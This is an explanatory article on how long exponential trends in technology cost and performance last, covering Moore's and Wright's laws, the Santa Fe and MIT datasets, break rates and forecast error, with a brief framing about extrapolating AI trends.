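# How long exponential trends in technology performance last, and what that implies for AI

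## What is an exponential performance trend, and what would a base rate for its length measure?

An exponential performance trend is a period in which a technology gets cheaper or better by a roughly constant percentage each year. The best-known example is the number of transistors on a computer chip, which has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found the same pattern in solar panels, industrial chemicals and DNA sequencing, at very different speeds. Engineers, investors and governments extend such trends to estimate what a technology will cost in ten or twenty years. AI forecasters do the same with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and with the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured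 by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. How far to trust these extrapolations depends partly on how similar trends have fared in the past.

### Constant percentages and logarithmic scales

Suppose one unit of a technology costs $100 and its cost falls by 10% a year. It costs $90 after one year, $81 after two and $72.90 after three. The dollar saving shrinks each year, but the percentage stays the same. The cost halves about every 6.6 years and is about $12 after 20 years. If it fell by $10 a year instead, it would reach zero in ten years. For a quantity that grows, the equivalent measure is the doubling time. At a constant rate, the halving or doubling time is the same from any point on the curve.

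On an ordinary vertical axis, a price that falls at a constant percentage rate appears as a curve that flattens out, and changes in the rate are hard to see. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a drop from $100 to $50 is as tall as a drop from $10 to $5. A constant percentage change therefore appears as a straight line, a faster rate as a steeper line, and a change of rate as a kink.

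Two data points are enough to calculate an average doubling time. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* puts the average microprocessor at 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. That is a factor of about 25 million, or 24.6 doublings in 50 years, which averages one every 2.03 years. The average would be the same if growth had been very fast until 1990 and slow afterwards, so we need the data points in between to tell whether there was one trend or several.

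A performance curve is a time series of a technology's unit cost or performance. It means little unless its functional unit, such as a watt of solar capacity or a bit of storage, stays the same throughout. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) included only series that kept the same functional unit over the whole period. They concede that the match is never perfect, since a transistor inside a modern chip differs a good deal from the earlier transistors that were separate components. Some curves plot the best performance that any technology had reached by each date, rather than following a single technology. Such a curve, called a record envelope, can stall but never get worse, because a worse product doesn't set a record.

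### Moore's law and Wright's law

The original Moore's law concerned only chips. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) considered the number of components per circuit that minimized the cost per component. That number was about 50 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason why this rate would not hold for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

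Later researchers turned this into a hypothesis about technology in general. The generalised Moore's law holds that a technology's unit cost falls exponentially with time:

p(t) = p0 · exp(μt)

Here p(t) is the cost after t years, p0 is the cost at the start, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when costs fall. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log p(t) = log p0 + μt, the straight line of the logarithmic chart, with μ as its slope. The halving time is 0.693 divided by the size of μ. For a fall of 10% a year, μ is the natural logarithm of 0.9, or −0.105, and the halving time is 6.6 years, as before. μ is close to the yearly percentage change when a trend is slow, but the gap widens as the trend gets faster. Farmer and Lafond estimate μ at −0.50 for the cost of a transistor, which means a fall of 39% a year rather than 50%.

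Wright's law is older. The aerospace engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 from the costs of building aeroplanes, and it ties cost to experience instead of the calendar:

p = a · x^(−w)

In this formula, x is cumulative production (the number of units ever made), a is the cost of the first unit, and w sets the strength of the effect. Unit cost drops by a constant factor every time cumulative production doubles (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*); each doubling multiplies it by 2^(−w). For solar panels the drop is about 20% per doubling, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, which corresponds to a w of about 0.32. The annual drop depends on how fast production grows. At 20% per doubling, cost falls by about 7% a year if cumulative production doubles every three years, but by less than 4% a year if it doubles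 every six. Under Wright's law, a trend that looks exponential in time can therefore slow down without any change in w, because cumulative production takes longer to double.

### Deviations and breaks

Real costs deviate from the trend line, and Farmer and Lafond model them as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by μ, the drift, plus a random shock. The volatility is the standard deviation of these yearly changes. For solar modules, they estimate a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, these numbers imply that the price rises in about one year in four even while the trend is intact.

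A temporary deviation is a departure from the trend after which the old rate resumes. A trend break is a lasting change in the slope, upward or downward. A sudden jump in cost that never reverses is not a trend break either if costs then fall at the old rate again, but it will still make forecasts wrong.

It takes time to tell a temporary deviation from a lasting break. Nagy and colleagues had solar price data up to 2009, and they attributed a rise in the last years of the series to more expensive materials and other effects. Industry experts expected the rise to be temporary, and it was. By 2013, in Farmer and Lafond's data, a watt of module capacity cost $0.82, and the average decline since 1980 was still about 10% a year. But the start of a lasting break would have looked much the same in 2009, so the experts had to base their confidence on knowledge of the industry rather than the shape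 of the curve.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of cases in a population that have a given feature, measured before considering the details of the case at hand. The population is called the reference class. If 30 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a town closed within three years, the base rate of early closure is 30%, and the owner of a new restaurant would need good reasons to expect much better odds.

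Any case belongs to many classes at once, and Hájek points out in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. He argues that this problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, not only the one that equates probability with frequency. For example, Farmer and Lafond compare solar power with two other sources of electricity. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term direction, and nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Someone who had used "ways of making electricity" as the reference class for solar panels would have forecast badly. "Products made of semiconductors" would have worked better, but that is much easier to see now than it was in 1960.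 Forecasters face the same choice with AI training compute, which they can class with other trends in computing or with other cases of rapidly rising spending.

A base rate requires both a reference class and an event to count, and the question "how long do exponential trends last?" doesn't specify the event.

### Forecast error, break rate and lifetime

A base rate for how long trends last could refer to any of three quantities. Forecast error is how far an extrapolation is likely to miss h years ahead. The break rate, or hazard rate, is the probability that the slope changes in the next year, given that it has not changed yet. The lifetime is the number of years from the start of a trend to its end. People often confuse these quantities, for example by treating a good record of forecasts as proof that trends rarely break.

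A forecast that extends a trend can be nearly right at its target date even if the trend ends much earlier. Suppose a technology has become 10% cheaper every year for a decade and now costs $100. A forecaster predicts that the price will keep falling 10% a year for the next ten years. Instead, it falls 10% a year for two more years, 4% a year for the next four, and 16% a year for the four after that. The price ends at about $34, close to the forecast of $35.

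| Year | Yearly fall since the previous row | Forecast | Actual cost | Actual compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $100.0 | $100.0 | – |
| 2 | 10% | $81.0 | $81.0 | equal |
| 6 | 4% | $53.1 | $68.8 | 29% higher |
| 10 | 16% | $34.9 | $34.3 | 2% lower |

The ten-year forecast was almost exactly right, even though the slope changed twice over that period. The original trend ended in year 2, after lasting twelve years. The six-year forecast, made on the same day by the same method, was off by 29%.

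A forecast can also be poor when the break rate is zero. Even if a technology with the drift and volatility of solar modules kept the same drift forever, and the forecaster knew that drift exactly, random shocks would still accumulate. After ten years, their combined effect would have a standard deviation of 0.15 times the square root of 10, or 0.47 on the logarithmic scale, so an actual cost 60% above the forecast would not be unusual.

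Measuring a break rate, unlike measuring forecast error, requires deciding how large a change in slope counts as a break. If a cost that was falling 10% a year starts falling 9% a year, after ten years it will be 12% higher than the old trend implied. If it stops falling altogether, it will be nearly three times as high as the old trend implied. A study that counts both changes as breaks will report a higher hazard rate than one that counts only complete stops, even if both use the same data.

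How long a trend lasted also depends on how it is defined. In 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore reported that his ten-year projection had come true and lowered the expected pace from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years, partly because newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. The trend lasted until about 1975 if it is defined as a doubling every year, but was still going in 2021 if it is defined as exponential growth in the number of transistors. Anyone who extended the yearly doubling from 1975 to 1985, when the true pace was a doubling every two years, would have overestimated the number of transistors by a factor of 32.

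Converting a hazard rate into a lifetime requires an assumption about how the hazard changes with a trend's age. If every trend has a 5% chance of breaking each year, regardless of age, the average lifetime is 20 years, half of all trends break within 14 years, and 36% outlast 20. These figures no longer follow if the hazard rises or falls with age. The common claim that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-curve is little help in estimating a lifetime, because the ceiling could be five years away or fifty.

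Most observed lifetimes are also incomplete, because the data start after the trend began or stop before it ended. Statisticians call this censoring. For example, many of the chemical price series that Farmer and Lafond used stop around 1972 because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published that year. If a price fell steadily for the 17 years up to that point, the trend lasted at least 17 years, but its full length is unknown.

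Ignoring censoring can make trends seem much shorter-lived than they are. Imagine that researchers follow ten trends for up to 15 years each. Three break, after 5, 8 and 12 years, and seven are still running when the data stop. The three complete lifetimes average 8.3 years, but that sample is biased because it excludes any trend that lasts longer than 15 years. The usual remedy is to divide the number of breaks by the total years during which a break could have occurred. This gives 3 breaks in 130 trend-years, or 2.3% a year. At a constant hazard, the average lifetime would be 43 years, five times the naive figure. But that is nearly three times the longest observation period, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data.

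Forecast error is the easiest of the three quantities to measure, because researchers can measure it directly by hindcasting. They pick a past date, fit the trend using only the data available then, and compare the resulting forecast with what happened. Nagy and colleagues scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as just as bad as a forecast of half. Repeating this from every possible starting year produces many forecasts from a short series, although they overlap and are far from independent.

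Such a test measures breaks only by the forecast error they cause. Farmer and Lafond say that their data contain several clear breaks, which they did not model separately, and that breaks are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". Their finding about forecast error is compatible with rare large breaks and also with frequent small ones that partly cancel, as in the invented series above. These two patterns would have very different implications for whether a particular trend will still hold next year.

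## What do the historical databases contain?

To tell rare large breaks from frequent small ones, researchers would need long, closely spaced records of many technologies. Neither of the two best-known collections has records that are both long and closely spaced. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems in New Mexico, has yearly cost series without gaps, but most cover less than twenty years. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have series that span decades, a few more than a century, but with a data point only every few years.

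### Yearly costs from the Santa Fe Institute

Nagy and colleagues tested forecasting formulas in 2013 on 62 technologies from the institute's Performance Curve Database. They sorted the technologies into chemicals, hardware, energy and "other". For each one they had the inflation-adjusted unit cost and the amount produced in every year of a span between 10 and 39 years. They needed the production figures to compare Moore's law with Wright's. They chose the technologies by availability, searching research articles, government reports and market research and keeping any series with a constant functional unit, at least ten years of data and no missing years. They expect significant measurement errors and have no direct way to quantify them, but hope that errors from many independent sources are random rather than systematic.

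Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from the same database and added a few series, such as the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome. After removing technologies that were too similar to others, they had 66. They then tested each series for improvement and dropped it if a technology with no trend would show such a fall in cost by luck more than 10% of the time. This removed 13 technologies and left 53.

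Six of the thirteen are energy technologies: crude oil, gasoline, nuclear electricity, gas-fired power plants, onshore gas pipelines and Brazilian ethanol. The others are corn, cane sugar, gas cookers and four chemicals. The test removed six of the ten energy technologies, but only four of the 43 chemicals and no computer hardware. Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 are chemicals, a category that here includes metals such as aluminium and titanium.

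Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies that weren't improving or whose prices were too erratic to show whether they were. The cost of Brazilian ethanol fell by about 5% a year on average and that of American milk by 2%, but they dropped ethanol and kept milk because milk's decline was much steadier.

### Performance over decades from MIT

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee started the MIT collection in 2006. They instead followed a function, such as storing information, across all the devices that have performed it. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) describes the result as six curves for the storage, transport and processing of information, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. The storage data run from punch cards through magnetic tape and magnetic disks to optical disks, and the processing data run from mechanical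 calculators to integrated circuits. Each curve includes only record-setting performance, and many years have no observation. Koh and Magee extended the method to energy technology in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*.

Magee and his colleagues later switched to narrower units, which they call technological domains. A domain consists of products that perform one function using one body of knowledge, so incandescent lamps and LEDs are separate domains even though both provide light. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to a metric that includes the factors buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. The improvement rate, k, corresponds to μ in the generalised Moore's law, but k is positive because it measures rising performance rather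 than falling cost.

The original set had 28 domains, and Triulzi and Magee (2020) added permanent magnets and hybrid corn in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*. The median series in their table spans 35 years but has only 11 or 12 data points. The series for transmitting information by electrical cable has ten points between 1858 and 1983, an average of one every 14 years, so it could miss a decade of stagnation. No series runs past 2015, and eight stop before 2000. The researchers calculated the rates using only record-breaking points and, where the series was long enough, only those after 1976, when their patent data begin. A published rate may therefore describe only the last part of a curve that starts in the 1880s.

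Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, found that all 28 original domains fit an exponential well. This is weaker evidence of unbroken trends than it may seem. One of their criteria was an R² above 0.7, meaning that the fitted line accounts for more than 70% of the variation in the data. But a single straight line fitted to noiseless data on a logarithmic scale has an R² of about 0.97 even if the rate of improvement doubles halfway through, and about 0.80 even if improvement stops there. They also checked the confidence intervals of their fits, but those measure how precisely the data determine the average slope, not whether the slope changed.

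According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020), the measured domains account for less than 15% of US patents, and researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-run performance in software or clinical medicine. To fill the gap, Singh and his co-authors estimated improvement rates for 1,757 domains from patents instead of performance data. Such estimates can be far off for individual technologies. For electronic computation, Triulzi and Magee's patent method gives a rate of 1.02 where the measured rate is 0.33, and for genome sequencing it gives 0.12 instead of 0.29. Because the method gives a single rate for each domain and not a time series, it can't be used to tell how long a trend lasts.

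### How fast technologies improve

In Farmer and Lafond's data on 53 technologies, the median drift is −0.07, so costs halve about every ten years. Costs fall most slowly for carbon black, a filler used in tyres, at about 1% a year. They fall fastest for DNA sequencing, at 57% a year (a drift of −0.84), which halves the cost every ten months.

The rates between these extremes fall into two clusters. Forty-eight technologies have drifts between −0.01 and −0.12. The next fastest is the laser diode at −0.36, followed by computer memory (DRAM), transistors, hard disks and DNA sequencing. Only five series therefore offer precedents for a cost that falls by 30% or more a year. Together they contain 121 yearly observations, 75 of them for transistors and DRAM, which are both products of the chip industry.

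The MIT collection covers a similar range of rates, but a much larger share of its technologies are fast. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists k for the original 28 domains, from 0.031 for electric motors to 0.651 for optical transmission of information. Because k is an exponent, a k of 0.651 means growth of 92% a year, although researchers often quote the range as 3% to 65% a year. The doubling times are 22 years for motors and 13 months for optical transmission. With magnets and hybrid corn included, the median rate is about 0.15, twice the Santa Fe median. Thirteen of the 30 domains have a rate above 0.2, compared with five of the 53 Santa Fe technologies, likely because the MIT list contains many information and imaging technologies and no bulk chemicals. The typical rate of improvement therefore depends on which technologies the compilers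 chose to include.

It is less clear why the rates differ so much. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) proposes two causes. The first is the number of interactions between components. Progress is slower if a change to one part forces changes to many others. Machines that carry power are harder to divide into independent modules than chips that process information, partly because neighbouring parts must match for power to pass efficiently. The second cause is scaling. Performance often depends on a design dimension raised to some exponent, and the higher the exponent, the more a given change in that dimension improves performance. The model fits the slow progress of motors and the fast progress of chips, but the evidence for it so far consists of facts that were already known.

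A few technologies appear in both collections. The MIT rates in the table below come from Triulzi and Magee.

| Technology | Santa Fe data: drift of cost | MIT data: improvement rate k |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | −0.10 (1980–2013) | 0.095 (1968–2009) |
| Wind turbines | −0.04 (Denmark, 20 yearly observations) | 0.092 (1970–2011) |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 (13 yearly observations from 2001) | 0.293 (1970–2004) |
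| Corn | −0.02, not significant (34 yearly observations) | 0.012, yield per acre (1996–2015) |

The two collections give almost the same rate of improvement for solar panels. Their rates for wind turbines differ by a factor of two, possibly because one series covers a single country. Corn yields rise in one collection, but the cost of corn shows no significant fall in the other, so whether corn counts as an improving technology depends on the metric.

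The two rates for DNA sequencing differ by a factor of almost three. Farmer and Lafond's estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 12 yearly changes, which varied a great deal, but the gap between the two rates is still more than twice its standard error. The main reason for the gap is probably an abrupt acceleration in 2008, when sequencing centres switched to a new generation of machines. The acceleration falls in the middle of the Santa Fe series, but the MIT series ends in 2004.

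### Why the series are too short to measure lifetimes

The Santa Fe data have no gaps between years, but most of the series are short. Farmer and Lafond list the number of yearly observations for each technology, and the distribution for the 53 they kept is as follows.

| Yearly observations | Number of series | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 4 | sorbitol, carbon black |
| 10–14 | 19 | DNA sequencing, laser diodes, ammonia |
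| 15–19 | 14 | styrene, Japanese beer |
| 20–26 | 10 | hard disks, Danish wind turbines |
| 34–40 | 5 | solar panels, DRAM, transistors |
| 79 | 1 | American milk |

The median series has 15 observations, or 14 yearly changes. Half of the series have between 13 and 21 observations, and only the series for milk has more than 40.

Suppose that every trend lasted exactly 40 years, and that a record of 14 yearly changes began at a random point in each one. About a third of the records would include the end of the trend. None would include both the beginning and the end, so none would show that the trend lasted 40 years. Records usually start in the year someone began collecting prices, so the trend's age at that point is also unknown.

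Pooling the 53 series, which contain 949 yearly changes, helps in estimating the average break rate. If 3% of trends broke each year, the pooled data would contain about 28 breaks, but most would be hard to detect. For example, the median drift is −0.07. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile, and their fitted line puts the volatility at this speed at about 0.07. If the cost of such a technology stops falling halfway through a record of 14 changes, the average yearly change differs between the two halves by 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.04. That is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the two that statisticians usually require. A typical series is thus too short to show reliably that a trend has stopped completely, let alone slowed by a third.

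Tests of long-range forecasts therefore depend heavily on the few long series. Farmer and Lafond used six observations to make each forecast, so a series needs at least 26 to allow a single forecast 20 years ahead. Nine series have that many. Of the 121 possible forecasts over exactly 20 years, 54 come from the milk series. Across all horizons up to 20 years, the six longest series supply 55% of the 6,391 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that weighting each technology equally did not change their results qualitatively, but a series that stops after 15 years provides no evidence about long horizons, however it is weighted.

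### Which way the gaps push a base rate

Both groups collected the data they could find, which were not a random sample. Nagy and his co-authors required at least ten years of published prices, which a product rarely has if it never sells or if a rival replaces it after five years. At MIT, Benson and Magee looked specifically for long series in reputable sources. Short-lived trends are therefore scarce in both collections, which makes trends look more durable than they are.

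Many of the chemical series end with the Boston Consulting Group's book of 1972. Counting them as censored avoids mistaking the end of the data for the end of the trends, but it doesn't correct for the data stopping just before the oil shock of 1973–74, which raised the cost of the raw materials for plastics and many other chemicals. If the series had continued for another decade, they would probably contain more interruptions and perhaps more lasting breaks.

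Many of the chemicals also depend on one another. Manufacturers make polyethylene from ethylene and polystyrene from styrene, and all four are in the sample. Low-density polyethylene appears twice, under slightly different names. A change in the price of oil or in the growth of the plastics industry can affect a dozen series at once, so the 53 series contain far fewer than 53 independent trends. This makes any estimate of the break rate less certain than it would be with 53 independent series, but it doesn't bias the estimate up or down.

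Excluding technologies that were not improving introduces hindsight. Farmer and Lafond applied their test to each whole series, including years that a forecaster at the start could not have seen. A technology that became cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for the next ten would probably fail the test and be dropped, even though its trend clearly broke. Someone forecasting today does not know whether their technology's full series will pass. The result can also depend on which record is used. A series of 40 observations for primary magnesium has a drift of −0.04 and passed, while a series of 19 observations for magnesium has a drift of about zero and failed.

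Changes in quality mostly have the opposite effect. A small television from the 1950s and a much better one from twenty years later each count as one unit, so the price per set understates how much televisions improved. In electricity generation, part of the cost increase at coal and nuclear plants paid for cleaner and safer operation. Quality changes can also create false breaks in a trend. If manufacturers stop lowering the price and instead offer a larger screen for the same money, the cost curve flattens even though the technology is improving as fast as before. Farmer and Lafond believe that units of constant quality would have made their forecasts more accurate, but they judged that adjusting the data would take too much work, and dropping every questionable series would have left them with very little data.

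They did test whether their results depended on particular technologies, by repeating the analysis 10,000 times and discarding a random half of the sample each time. The growth of forecast errors kept the same shape, so it's unlikely that a handful of unusual series drives the result. The test can't reveal a bias that all the series share, such as the absence of technologies that failed early. The shared biases mostly make breaks look rarer than they are, so a break rate estimated from these 53 series is more likely to be too low than too high.

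### Collections with other selection rules

An undated open database on GitHub has more than 100,000 data points on only seven engineering systems, including passenger aircraft, rockets, cars and refrigerators. It can fill in the years between records for those systems, but it adds few independent cases.

The research group AI Impacts instead looked for trends that had stopped. Its *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers 11 series, with 23 periods of progress and 18 plateaus. The periods of progress lasted between 5 and 78 years, with an average of 20. Neither the Santa Fe nor the MIT collection records how long trends lasted. But AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye. The 20-year average is also likely to be too short as an estimate for trends in general, because trends that were still running were less likely to be included.

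## Does progress follow time or cumulative production?

How long a cost trend lasts depends partly on whether costs fall with time, as in the generalised Moore's law, or with cumulative production, as in Wright's law. A slowdown in production slows the fall in cost only under Wright's law.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared six laws that each express the logarithm of unit cost as a linear function of one or two other quantities.

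| Law | Cost depends on | Idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | time | progress continues regardless of production |
| Wright | cumulative production | producers learn from experience |
| Lagged Wright | cumulative production a year earlier | experience takes time to have an effect |
| Goddard | annual production | large-scale production is cheaper per unit |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (SKC) | cumulative and annual production | experience and scale both matter |
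| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | experience and outside progress both matter |

They scored the laws by hindcasting and fitted each one by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared distances between the line and the data. The forecasts started from the fitted line rather than the last observed cost, so if a technology's cost was above or below its trend when the forecast began, the forecast was off from the first year.

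Forecasting with Moore's law requires only a date, but forecasting with Wright's law requires the cumulative production at that date. That figure is known in a hindcast, but a real forecaster would have to predict it.

Wright's law produced the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. Errors grew slightly faster under Moore's law, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Goddard's law was significantly worse at short horizons. Errors grew significantly faster under the SKC law than under Wright's, which the researchers attribute to the SKC law's extra parameter. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

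Predictions from Goddard's law were almost as accurate as those from the other laws, so the scale of production, rather than accumulated experience, may explain much of the predictability. The two explanations are easiest to tell apart when annual production falls, because cumulative production still rises, but that rarely happens in the Santa Fe data.

Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's model from the final comparison. It fitted past data well but made large and inconsistent forecast errors, a sign of overfitting. The cause is that time and the logarithm of cumulative production usually rise together, so the data can't show how much of the decline belongs to each. Suppose that, in logarithms, cost has fallen by 0.10 a year and cumulative production has grown by 0.20 a year. At least three versions of the model fit these data perfectly:

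- a time trend of −0.10 a year and no effect of experience
- a Wright exponent w of 0.5 and no time trend
- a Wright exponent of 1.0 and a time trend that raises cost by 0.10 a year

If growth in cumulative production then slows to 0.05 a year, the first version implies that cost will keep falling by 0.10 a year, the second that it will fall by 0.025, and the third that it will rise by 0.05. When the data are noisy, small random variations determine which version fits best.

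For the remaining five laws, the researchers measured the "root error", the square root of the size of the logarithmic error, because it grows roughly in a straight line with the forecast horizon. They found that it grew by about 2.5% a year, which means that the root error rises by about 0.025 a year, not that a forecast gets 2.5% worse each year. The logarithmic error itself grows as the square of the root error.

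Suppose the root error starts at 0.17, using base-10 logarithms. After ten years it is 0.42. The square of 0.42 is 0.176, and 10 to the power of 0.176 is 1.5, so the forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. After 20 years it is off by a factor of 2.8.

For solar power, the expected errors were larger. Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

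### Why the two laws give nearly the same forecasts

The near-tie between Moore and Wright has a simple explanation, which Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose that cost falls exponentially at rate μ, and that cumulative production x grows exponentially at rate r:

p(t) = p0 · exp(μt)

x(t) = x0 · exp(rt)

The second equation gives the time at which cumulative production reaches any level x:

t = (1/r) · ln(x/x0)

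Substituting this for t in the first equation removes time altogether:

p = p0 · exp((μ/r) · ln(x/x0)) = p0 · (x/x0)^(μ/r)

This is Wright's law, with w equal to −μ/r. Any technology whose cost falls exponentially while its cumulative production grows exponentially therefore fits both laws, whatever causes the decline.

Lafond and colleagues, for example, estimate μ at −0.121 and r at 0.318 for solar modules, using 41 yearly observations. Sahal's identity then gives a w of 0.121 divided by 0.318, or 0.38, which matches their direct estimate from the cost and production data. When r is 0.318, cumulative production doubles every 2.2 years, and Moore's law and Wright's law both imply that cost falls by 23% in that time.

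Nagy and colleagues checked the identity on all 62 technologies and found that the directly estimated exponents were close to the predicted ones. Lafond and colleagues confirmed this with a different method on 51 technologies. The match is looser where production was erratic. For wind turbines, the exponent predicted from their figures is 0.11, but the direct estimate is 0.07.

Cumulative production usually stays close to an exponential even when annual production does not, because one bad year changes the running total only slightly. Its logarithm therefore usually rises almost linearly with time. For primary aluminium, the yearly growth rate of production had a standard deviation of 0.256, compared with only 0.040 for cumulative production.

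When production grows slowly, Wright's law can require implausible exponents. In Lafond and colleagues' data, cumulative milk production grew by only 0.7% a year, while the cost measure fell by 2.0% a year. Attributing the whole decline to experience requires an exponent of 2.6, which means that cost falls by 83% with every doubling of cumulative production. At 0.7% a year, a doubling takes about a century. A time trend seems a more natural description, although the exponent depends on a rough estimate of how much milk farmers had produced before the series began.

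Lafond and colleagues then compared the forecasts of the two laws. They used 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 improving technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, for which they had no production data, and electric cookers, whose production had not grown. They forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from six years of data at a time, assuming that future cumulative production was known.

Even with this advantage, Wright's law performed only slightly better than Moore's. Their forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law did best at the longest horizons, but the researchers put little weight on this because few of their data series were long enough to test such forecasts.

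Neither law consistently fits the fastest-improving technologies better. Wright's law leaves slightly less unexplained variation in yearly costs than Moore's for transistors and computer memory, but more for hard disks and laser diodes.

An earlier test, Alberth's *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve* (2008), instead found Wright's law vastly superior to a time trend, according to Lafond and colleagues. Alberth set the forecast horizon in doublings of cumulative production, from one to six, whereas Lafond and colleagues set it in years. The data were different too, so the disagreement may come from the sample, the method or both. The later tests each cover more than 50 technologies and agree with each other, so a near-tie is the better-supported result. But production of those technologies grew exponentially, so the near-tie is weak evidence of what would happen if that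 growth stopped.

### Cases in which time and production diverge

A close fit to Wright's law doesn't show that production lowers costs, because low costs also raise production. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) explains this problem with a model that Nordhaus used to show how such a fit can mislead.

Suppose the cost of a product falls by 5% a year because of progress elsewhere, and experience making it has no effect. Demand would grow by 5% a year at a constant price, and each 1% fall in price adds another 1%. Production then grows by about 10% a year, and eventually so does cumulative production. A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production will find a Wright exponent of 5 divided by 10, or 0.5. Cost will seem to fall by 29% with each doubling of cumulative production, but a government that paid for extra production would not lower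 the cost.

To separate the two effects, researchers need a period in which demand didn't depend much on price and production didn't grow exponentially. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found one in the United States during the Second World War. Military needs largely determined how many weapons the government ordered, and production rose steeply, levelled off and then fell.

Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Monthly output peaked at 400 vehicles in September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per vehicle fell almost throughout. This counts against Goddard's law, under which lower output should have raised the cost. It doesn't distinguish Wright's law from Moore's, because cumulative production and time both kept increasing.

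To separate the effects of time and cumulative production, the researchers combined data on many products whose cumulative production grew at different speeds. They estimated how much cost changed each month with cumulative production held fixed, and how much it changed as cumulative production increased. In the labour data, for example, hours per unit fell by an average of 6.6% a month. The time trend accounted for 2.2 percentage points of that fall, and growth in cumulative production accounted for the other 4.4 (20.1% a month multiplied by an estimated exponent of 0.217).

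| Wartime data | Average monthly fall | Due to time trend | Due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 33% | 67% |
| Unit cost, 523 military products | 0.8% | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 54% | 46% |

The researchers conclude that time and experience contributed about equally. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), still describes the two effects as important "in roughly similar proportions".

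The exact split is uncertain because nobody knows how much of each product the manufacturers had made before the war, and the split depends on the estimate used. The researchers consider a time share above about 70% implausible. The evidence from contract prices is especially weak. When the researchers allowed each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out their main result.

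It is also unclear how far the result applies in peacetime. The time trend in the labour data is nearly 30% a year, much faster than most of the peacetime cost trends in the Santa Fe data. In this type of analysis, "time" stands for everything that doesn't vary with a product's own production, so the trend probably includes the rapid installation of new machinery during the war, which doesn't happen simply because time passes. Other wartime studies also disagree about particular factories. Lafond and colleagues cite Mishina's study of the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber, where productivity stopped growing when production slowed, but their own larger dataset doesn't show this as a general pattern.

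Technologies that improve before anyone sells them are evidence against a strict version of Wright's law. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, found substantial progress while cumulative production was close to zero, so production could not have been the main cause. Laboratory research and advances in other fields are more likely causes. In a 2016 study, Magee and his co-authors measured experience by patents per year instead of units produced. They found that costs fell exponentially in some domains where patenting had not grown exponentially.

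These cases rule out production as the only source of progress, but the wartime data strongly suggest that it has some effect. Most plausibly, progress depends on both production and other factors, in proportions that vary between technologies. The wartime researchers found that some products became much cheaper with experience and others hardly at all.

### What a slowdown in production does to a cost trend

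Under Wright's law, when production growth slows, the decline in cost slows gradually. Suppose annual production has grown by 30% a year for a long time, so cumulative production has too. Cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, roughly as it has for solar panels, and is now $100. Production growth then drops to 5% a year and stays there.

| Years after the slowdown | Growth of cumulative production that year | Fall in cost that year | Cost under Wright's law | Cost if the old trend had continued |
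|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 8.1% | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | 24% | 6.7% | $93 | $92 |
| 5 | 14% | 4.2% | $76 | $66 |
| 10 | 10% | 3.1% | $64 | $43 |
| 20 | 7% | 2.2% | $49 | $18 |

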